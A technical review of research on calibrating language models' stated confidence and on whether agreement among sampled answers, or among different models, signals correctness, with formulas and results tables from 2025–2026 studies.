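One might worry that a model could earn more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The expected reward shows that it can't. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)²

The expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. An answer with p = 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

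The log score wouldn't work in the same role. An answer with an honest confidence of 0.6 would have an expected reward of 0.6 + 0.6 ln(0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.4) = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other proper scoring rules only if those rules are suitably bounded.

However, RLCR doesn't restore the spread of answers. In the two-answer example, answer A has an expected reward of 0.36 and answer B has 0.16, so the best policy is still to give A every time and state 60% confidence. The stated confidence is then calibrated, but sample agreement is 100% for an answer that is correct 60% of the time.

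Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
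| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The middle row shows the scores a model would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer, so its ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is at chance. RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a similar experiment on mathematics problems, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

The base model in this table is badly calibrated. Damani and colleagues asked it to reason and then state a number, and base training gives no particular reason to expect that number to be accurate. This result is compatible with that of Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured agreement among direct answers.

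### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before reasoning, a model can only estimate its chance of solving a problem, but afterwards it can judge the particular answer it reached. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence at both points, with a separate target for each. If six of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the confidence stated before reasoning is 0.75 on every attempt. The target for the confidence stated afterwards is 1 on the six successful attempts and 0 on the other two. For each confidence, the model earns one point minus the squared distance from the target, and it earns another point for a correct answer.

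The first number's target is the same for all eight attempts, so its reward varied little and the other rewards outweighed it. As a result, the model used only a handful of values for that number. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the first number alone for 400 of the 500 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, and for 100 steps on a 30-billion-parameter one.

On mathematics problems like those in training, CALIBER's second stated confidence had an ECE of 0.028 for the smaller model, compared with 0.092 for RLCR and 0.059 for the best method that states only one confidence. For the larger model, CALIBER's advantage over RLCR was small (0.022 against 0.029), and RLCR had a slightly higher AUROC. Finlay and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same problems they report results on, so all these figures may be slightly too favorable.

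Swapping the two targets raised ECE for both models on all three sets of unfamiliar questions, which suggests that matching each target to its position matters. But the smaller model's confidence changed only slightly during reasoning on unfamiliar questions, rising by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and falling by 3.6 when it was wrong.

### Confidence stuck on a few high values

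During training, a reward can only act on confidence values that the model sometimes states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) found that, before calibration training, three small models each gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model mostly moved between a few dominant values, which corrected its average confidence without better separating right answers from wrong ones.

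The study traces this to the training updates. If the model states confidence value i with probability π_i, the update to that value's logit is proportional to

π_i · (u_i − J)

where u_i is the expected reward for stating value i and J is the average reward over all values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, but the model says 0.9 in 99% of its attempts and 0.3 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.3 is then only about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times as large.

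The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The method samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its correct responses get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. The method balances the training examples so that every target appears equally often. It trains the model on the confidence in every response, but on the reasoning only in correct ones.

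Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all five methods in the study. For RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. Even without CalibSFT, the RLCR model ranked test answers better than the original model, whose AUROC was 0.719, so the stuck values limit RLCR's gains but don't eliminate them.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

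BaseCal, a method from Tan and colleagues, leaves the post-trained model unchanged. The post-trained model generates an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that its base version assigns to the answer's tokens, given the question. This needs no answers labelled as correct or incorrect, but it requires running a second model. A version that uses less compute learns a linear map from the post-trained model's final activations to those of the base model, and calculates the probabilities from the mapped activations.

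Across three models and five sets of questions, the full method reduced ECE by an average of 43% compared with the best alternatives that also need no marked answers, and the version that needs less compute reduced it by 35%. That a simple linear map works this well suggests that post-training leaves much of the calibration information in the activations. But the remaining errors can be large. For Llama 3.1 8B, the full method reduced ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.526 to 0.296 on SQuAD, another set of factual questions.

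Tan and colleagues show that answers above a given confidence threshold are more often right with BaseCal, but fewer answers pass the same threshold when a method gives lower confidences. They don't report AUROC. Users of closed models can't apply BaseCal themselves because they can't access the base version.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Calibration training usually helps on new tasks, but less than on the tasks used in training. The table gives ECE on new tasks. In every row, rewarding only correctness made calibration worse.

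| Model, training task and test task | Before | Correctness only | With confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA to six other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 (RLCR) |
| Command R7B, mathematics to GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 (CALIBER) |
| Command R7B, mathematics to TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 (CALIBER) |
| Command R7B, mathematics to SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 (CALIBER) |
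| Qwen3-8B, mathematics to eight general sets | 0.469 | 0.515 | 0.312 (RLCR), 0.182 (RLCR after CalibSFT) |

RLCR's calibration error on new tasks was seven times its error on HotpotQA, and CALIBER's was three to eleven times its error on mathematics. Training also improved calibration more reliably than ranking, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. On GPQA, CALIBER reduced the smaller model's ECE by more than three quarters, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585. The model had become less confident on hard questions in general, without becoming better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its incorrect ones.

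Training can also lower accuracy. In Finlay and colleagues' tests of the larger model on GPQA, accuracy was 54.0% before training, 42.8% after RLCR, 58.0% after CALIBER, and 59.9% after training with rewards for correctness only.

BaseCal's linear map transferred to new question sets better than temperature scaling did. When Tan and colleagues trained the map on one set of questions and tested it on another, its average ECE was practically the same as when they trained and tested it on the same set. Temperature scaling, which is fitted to graded answers, was usually better calibrated than BaseCal on the set it was fitted to, but its ECE rose by an average of 0.089 on a new set, because a correction fitted to one level of accuracy doesn't suit another.

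## When a model repeats an answer, is the answer more likely to be right?

Developers often use agreement among a model's sampled answers to choose an answer and to decide whether to trust it. In almost every study, answers that a model repeats are right more often than answers that change between samples. The difference can be small, though, because a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

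### What more samples converge on

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several answers to a question and returns the most common one. It corrects errors when the right answers agree and the wrong ones differ from each other. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the model's most probable answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the vote's accuracy on a question therefore approaches 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows the chance that a vote gives the right answer to each question in the running example, with ties broken at random.

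| Samples | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

On Q3, a single sample is right one time in ten, but a vote over five samples is right less than one time in a hundred, so a user who samples more to be safe is more likely to get the wrong answer.

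The speed of convergence depends on the gap γ between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. If a question has M possible answers, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over K samples returns the most likely one with probability at least

1 − (M − 1) · exp(−Kγ²/2)

The gap on Q3 is 0.8, so ten samples are enough to guarantee a 96% chance that the vote picks the most likely answer. The gap on Q2 is only 0.2, so guaranteeing a 95% chance takes about 150 samples, although real votes need fewer. The formula is the same whether the most likely answer is right or wrong.

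Bay and Yearick measured this limit on voting with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, using 256 answers per problem from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% by about 64 samples and then hardly improved, even though at least one of the 256 samples was right on 88% of the problems. The right answer appeared in more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems. On the other problems voting solved, it won with half or fewer because the wrong answers were split.

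Voting has the same limit with stronger models, though their accuracy is higher. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, found that wrong answers outvoted right ones on more than a quarter of MATH-500 problems for both GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems, where a vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among the samples could have helped in the other 57%.

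Ma and Zhang also tried to correct answers chosen by vote. They drew eight more responses and changed the answer only if enough of these agreed on a different answer. More samples from the same model rarely changed the answer when five or six had to agree, and never did when seven or eight had to. Asking the model to write programs worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, the changes corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong, although they affected few distinct problems. A more accurate second model corrected more errors, but the combination did no better than that model alone.

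### Voting on hard questions

The average in the table stays near 0.50 while the values for individual questions move to 0 or 1. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, with 64 samples per question from two small models. The second column gives the share of questions on which a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample.

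| Model | Questions made worse | Average accuracy, one sample | Average accuracy, vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.2, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 0.2. If the right answer has probability 0.4 and is the most likely one, voting can raise accuracy by up to 0.6. Voting may therefore help someone who asks many questions, even though it is more likely to hurt than help someone with one hard question.

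Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the Qwen result is better evidence. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with about 30% on other questions. When Llama's samples agreed that much, the majority answer was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than in its low-agreement groups, but this happened on only 35 questions.

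### Agreement and correctness in 265,000 samples

Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (July 2026) tests agreement as a confidence signal on a much larger scale. It uses 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond and AIME.

The rank correlation between agreement and majority correctness was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark that Ding analysed, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was generally higher on AIME than on GPQA. One likely reason is that AIME answers can be any integer from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary more than they can among GPQA's four options.

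The table shows results on GPQA. The first and last rows come from the same questions, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Mean agreement | Majority right | Agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong in that group | Wrong in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

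GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more often than GPT-4.1 mini did, but was no more accurate. Accepting only answers with agreement of at least 0.8 would lower the error rate from 52% to 48% for GPT-4.1 and from 48% to 36% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 was also confidently wrong for every participant on 28% of the GPQA questions, though Ding notes that a few questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key.

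The participants did not record which version of each model they used, or when. Ding repeated the comparison between the two models and recorded their versions, using 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement (0.89 against 0.82), this time with identical accuracy. Its correlation between agreement and correctness was again lower (0.35 against 0.41), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for GPT-4.1's higher agreement without higher accuracy than for its lower correlation.

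On the 50 GPQA questions that Ding used to compare confidence signals, stated confidence seemed better than agreement for choosing which answers to keep. That advantage is doubtful because GPT-4.1 mini gave a readable confidence on only 39 of the questions, and Ding describes those 39 as a favourable subset. Averaging the rankings from agreement, stated confidence and P(True) gave an ECE of 0.13, against 0.30 for agreement alone.

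#### The order of the options

On multiple-choice questions, a model may repeat a letter partly because of its position in the list. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whatever option was there, compared with 25% if they chose all four letters equally often.

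Shuffling also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Avoiding D can't explain these drops, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters both before and after shuffling. The drops may be due to chance, since there were so few questions, or the models may have seen the questions in their published order during training. In either case, 50 matching samples with the options in one order are weaker evidence than they appear. If the order changed between samples, a model that preferred a position would give different answers.

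#### The check on Claude models

Ding repeated the GPQA test on three of Anthropic's models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable, had a mean agreement of 0.94, and its majority answer was right on 58% of the questions, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among answers with agreement of at least 0.8, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet.

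These results resemble those for GPT-4.1, but Ding calls them exploratory. The sample is small, the temperature was not controlled, and the Claude models reason internally even when asked for a direct answer. Sonnet's 0.74 is higher than any correlation in the main study, so for some models, agreement can be a good sign that an answer to a hard question is right.

When GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, about twice as often as their general preferences for certain letters would produce. The figures were 10 of 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6 of 12 for Opus, though the Opus result could be due to chance.

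### How a useful filter can keep most of the errors

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) studies models that are usually right. It tests GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of financial problems, including professional exams, and changes each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it, reordering its options or adding irrelevant text. Each kind of change has three variants, and agreement compares the model's answers to these with its answer to the original. Unlike repeated sampling of one prompt, this tests whether the model gives the same answer when the input changes.

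They report that 60% of all errors had an agreement score of at least 0.8. They also report that keeping only high-agreement answers cuts the error rate by about a third. Their counts show how both can be true:

| Agreement score | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All answers | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

An answer with low agreement was almost six times as likely to be wrong, so agreement is informative. But nearly 90% of the answers had high agreement, and a low error rate in a very large group can still produce most of the errors:

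share of errors kept = share of answers kept × error rate among them / overall error rate = 0.897 × 5.8% / 8.7% = 0.60

The filter keeps 60% of the errors, whereas it would keep about 90% if agreement were unrelated to correctness. It also discards about two right answers for every wrong one. This may be acceptable if a person reviews the discarded answers, but the answers the filter keeps can still be wrong.

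Zhang, Gondara and Novikova argue that the problem doesn't depend on the threshold, because the share of answers that are wrong despite high agreement hardly changes between thresholds of 0.6 and 1. For multiple-choice questions, this is mostly a result of how the agreement score is calculated. The score is one minus the entropy of the answers, scaled by its maximum. With four answers, the score is 1 if all agree, and the next highest possible score is 0.59, when one differs. Only unanimous answers can therefore meet any threshold from 0.6 to 1. Testing whether stricter agreement removes more errors would require more variants or samples.

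The share of errors with high agreement also varied between the question sets, from 48% on the easier of two financial analyst exams to 83% on calculations from company reports. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key rather than in the models' answers.

Both models made high-agreement errors on the same 159 items, compared with about 45 expected if they failed independently. That baseline is somewhat low, because a difficult question makes both models more likely to fail.

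### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely response is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that response. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

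Tan, Sun and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate errors from right answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. This follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, which is at its minimum when all the samples have the same meaning. A self-consistent error therefore looks at least as safe as any right answer.

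Methods that don't count samples also did worse on these errors, but the drop was smaller. P(True) had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.75. Probes trained on the model's activations did better, and adding a probe on a second model's activations helped further. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the second probe raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87.

A second model helped because the errors were often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure measures something different from Ding's figure for shared errors. Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and with four options there are just three wrong answers to choose from. Tan, Sun and colleagues included questions that the second model answered correctly, and their questions were not multiple choice.

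### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Whether voting can correct an error depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with the collision index, the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random from the same question, give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give answer a, the index is

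C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

On Q3, all nine wrong samples give the same answer, so C = 1. On Q4, four wrong samples give one answer and three give another, so C = (4 × 3 + 3 × 2)/(7 × 6) = 0.43. If those seven samples had all given different wrong answers, C would be 0, and the right answer would have won the vote with its three samples.

Models that reason usually differ from other models in size and training as well, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered problems from five benchmarks eight times in each mode. The collision index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

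| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379, 0.509 | 0.297, 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141, 0.263 | 0.096, 0.193 |
| AMC (another mathematics competition) | 0.218, 0.253 | 0.163, 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650, 0.771 | 0.609, 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601, 0.748 | 0.590, 0.771 |

Since reasoning also makes the models more accurate, the errors that remain might come from problems where one wrong answer is especially likely. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. The ten comparisons involve only two models from one family, so they are not ten independent tests. Four reasoning models and four others, from three families, showed the same pattern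 less consistently.

Voting should help less when wrong answers coincide, but reasoning also reduced the number of problems where this matters. When more than half of the samples are right, the right answer wins however the errors are distributed. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average.

The two effects roughly cancelled in overall accuracy. Voting over eight samples raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. But the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with, and voting removed about a quarter of each group's errors. When only a minority of samples were right, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

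Althoubi suggests that agreement failed to identify the questions on which voting hurt in Bahuguna's study because errors were concentrated. That can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was trained to reason in this way, yet their agreement was still a poor guide. Bahuguna treats the cause as an open problem.

### Independent samples from one distribution

Samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws from the same answer distribution. A hundred of them reveal that distribution precisely but add no new evidence about the question. Matching samples are therefore different from matching reports from several witnesses, though people often treat them the same way. On Q3, agreement on the wrong answer is about 0.9 because the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9.

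Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether this explains all the agreement behind wrong majority answers. A run here is one set of samples for one question. For each run with a wrong majority, they estimated the model's preferences among the answers from its other runs on that question. They then simulated independent samples with those preferences and compared the agreement among them with the real agreement:

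coverage = simulated agreement / real agreement

A coverage of 1 means that fixed preferences and independent sampling explain all the agreement. For five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, coverage was between 1.00 and 1.06 on both GPQA and AIME. Values slightly above 1 come from estimating the preferences with few runs. For the GPT-4.1 models, coverage was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA and between 0.59 and 0.78 on AIME, so some of the agreement remained unexplained.

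The comparison can't show that GPT-4.1 differs from the open models, because the data came from different procedures. Zhang, Tang and colleagues sampled the open models themselves with a fixed prompt, but took the GPT-4.1 results from Ding's study, in which each participant wrote a prompt. Differences between prompts could produce the unexplained part on their own. Suppose the model gives wrong answer A nine times in ten with half the prompts, and wrong answer B nine times in ten with the other half. Agreement within each run is 0.9. But preferences averaged over many runs are split evenly between A and B, and 50 independent samples from an even split have an average agreement of about 0.56. Coverage would then be 0.62, even though the samples within each run were independent.

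When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let preferences vary between runs, their simulation produced more agreement on AIME than the real runs did. Telling the two explanations apart would require sampling GPT-4.1 with the fixed procedure used for the open models.

Repeated answers are even weaker evidence if they come from one unfinished line of reasoning. Some systems save computation by interrupting a reasoning model at intervals, asking for its current answer, and stopping once several consecutive answers agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested this on 1,500 reasoning traces from a 7-billion-parameter model working on MATH-500. The first answer to appear three times in a row was right 50.5% of the time, while the final answers in the same traces were right 90.7% of the time.

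Early in a trace, the model often had no settled answer and gave a placeholder because the prompt required one. In a test with two models, asking the same question in different words at the same point in the first tenth of the trace gave a different answer 54% of the time. Requiring longer agreement reduced the errors but also eliminated most of the savings. None of the 3,520 stopping rules that Mo and colleagues tried met the standards for accuracy and savings they had set in advance.

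### What agreement is good for

Stopping when complete samples agree saves computation. In a simulation with Ding's data, a system that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Bahuguna's version drew eight samples and continued to 64 only if fewer than three quarters of them agreed. It almost matched the accuracy of always drawing 64, while using 63% as many samples for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama. High agreement is a good reason to stop because more samples would probably return the same answer, whether or not it is right.

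Agreement can also rank answers well. In Althoubi's tests of the two Qwen3 models, its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500 and between 0.81 and 0.89 on the other benchmarks. The AUROC was slightly higher with reasoning off. These figures are much more encouraging than the correlations in Ding's study, and part of the difference probably comes from how much the models guess.

Althoubi shows how guessing limits every confidence signal on multiple-choice questions. Let a be a model's accuracy and g the chance of guessing right. If the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, it knows a share k = (a − g)/(1 − g) of the answers. No signal can separate its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC is

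k/a + ½ · (1 − k) · g/a

Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA, where g is 0.25, so k is 0.18 and the limit is about 0.73. Its AUROC of 0.605 for agreement is therefore less poor than it looks. Agreement is likely to seem weakest on the hardest multiple-choice tests, where no other measure computed from the model's own output could do very well either.

Adding other confidence signals to the vote has not helped much. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident samples, across eight models and five benchmarks. None significantly improved on a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations, and the weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. Bahuguna's measurements suggest one reason. After writing out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B had nearly total confidence in its chosen letter, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. Within a question, its confidence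 was no higher in right samples than in wrong ones.

Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model can be counterproductive. In Ding's data, a system that did this with the GPT-4.1 models was at most 36% accurate, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question gave 40%. The larger model was no more accurate on the low-agreement questions.

Before relying on an agreement threshold, a developer needs some questions with known answers from the intended task. Using the same questions to choose the settings will make the measured error rate too low. Li and Long compared 25 settings for GPT-4.1 mini on school mathematics problems, varying choices such as the number of samples, and picked the one with the fewest errors. Their upper limit on its error rate should have held in 95% of trials but was too low in 22.5%. A developer can avoid this problem by testing the chosen setting on new questions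 or by using a higher limit that accounts for the number of settings compared.

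## When several models agree, is the answer more likely to be right?

Answers that several models agree on are usually right more often than other answers, but models share so many errors that nine models' votes can carry little more information than two independent votes. A second model can add evidence about the question itself if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, while more samples from one model only show its answer distribution more precisely.

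### Agreement expected by chance

Two accurate models often agree even if their errors are independent. For example, if each is right on 95% of questions, both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. They are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of questions, so an observed figure of 91% would be almost no evidence that they share weaknesses.

Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed it to compare image classifiers with people. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the expected share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong is

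c_exp = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂

If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most it could be. To see that κ measures shared errors, let b be the share of questions that both models get wrong. Both are right on a share 1 − p₁ − p₂ + b, so c_obs = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2b. Independent errors would give b = p₁p₂, so

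c_obs − c_exp = 2(b − p₁p₂)

κ is therefore positive only when the models are wrong together more often than chance predicts. The table shows how it varies for two models that each miss 50 of 1,000 questions.

| Questions both get wrong | Both right or both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | −0.05 |
| 2.5 (expected by chance) | 90.5% | 0 |
| 25 | 95.0% | 0.47 |
| 50 | 100% | 1 |

The middle column can only vary between 90% and 100%, while κ covers nearly the whole range from no shared errors to identical ones. When two models differ in accuracy, κ can't reach 1, because the less accurate model makes some errors that the other doesn't. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the maximum κ is 0.64.

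Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which questions a model misses. In three experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, image classifiers were more consistent with one another than people were, but in two of the experiments their consistency with people was close to zero. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 newer vision models on recognizing objects from silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those 34 were as consistent with the observers as the observers were with each other.

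### Counting which wrong answer each model gives

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Suppose a second model answers the four questions in the running example. It is right on Q1 and Q2, picks the same wrong option as the first model on Q3, and a different wrong option on Q4. The two models are right and wrong on the same questions, so κ is 1, but they give the same answer on only three of the four.

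Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that takes this into account. It keeps the formula for κ but redefines both quantities. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the two models give the same answer when each draws one at random from its answer distribution. If q₁(i) and q₂(i) are the probabilities they give option i, then

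c_obs = average over questions of Σ_i q₁(i) · q₂(i)

For questions with m options, expected agreement is

c_exp = q̄₁q̄₂ + (1 − q̄₁)(1 − q̄₂)/(m − 1)

where q̄₁ and q̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give the right option. The last term assumes that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If only the final answers are available, each gets a probability of 1. For the two models above, with four options per question, c_obs is 0.75 and c_exp is 0.25 + 0.25/3 = 0.33, so CAPA is 0.63.

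CAPA also depends on how confident the models are, because it uses probabilities. If we compare the first model with a copy of itself, using its sample shares as probabilities, two random answers match 67% of the time on average and CAPA is only 0.51. A low CAPA can therefore mean that two models make different mistakes, or just that their answers are widely spread.

Raw agreement can also be high because both models favour one answer. Two models that each say "yes" to a random 95% of questions agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure from survey research, would be 0 here. It has the same formula as error consistency, but it usually compares the answers themselves and calculates expected agreement from how often each model gives each answer. If both models always choose option A, raw agreement is 1.0. Goel and colleagues report a kappa of 0 for this case, although the formula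 gives 0/0. They consider this kind of kappa unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, where the order of the options is arbitrary.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure similarity among 130 models on MMLU-Pro and another set of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, but tuning concentrates a model's probabilities, which may explain part of the difference.

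### When both models are wrong

A simpler measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated it for every pair of models on two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
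| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The last column assumes that models are equally likely to pick each wrong option, which is rarely true. If 70% of wrong answers to a question go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the third, then when two models err independently, they will still pick the same wrong option 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time. Some of the excess agreement therefore comes from popular wrong options. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allow for this by estimating chance agreement from the wrong answers of all the other models in their study. The cause of the agreement matters less to a user, who gets the same wrong answer twice either way, than to someone studying why models agree.

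Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more errors, even after accounting for developer. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, having the same developer added 7, and having the same architecture added 8.

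One possible reason is that accurate models no longer make careless errors, so the questions they still miss are mostly ones with one misleading option. However, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main cause. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models' errors look more alike. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key, and two models give the true answer to all of them. On the other 980, the models err independently and choose wrong options at random. If each errs on 30% of those, they will be marked wrong together on about 108 questions, with the same answer on 46% of them. If each errs on only 5%, they will be marked wrong together on about 22 questions, with the same answer on 93%. Accurate models may also be growing genuinely more alike, as Kim and colleagues suggest, but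 their regression can't separate these explanations.

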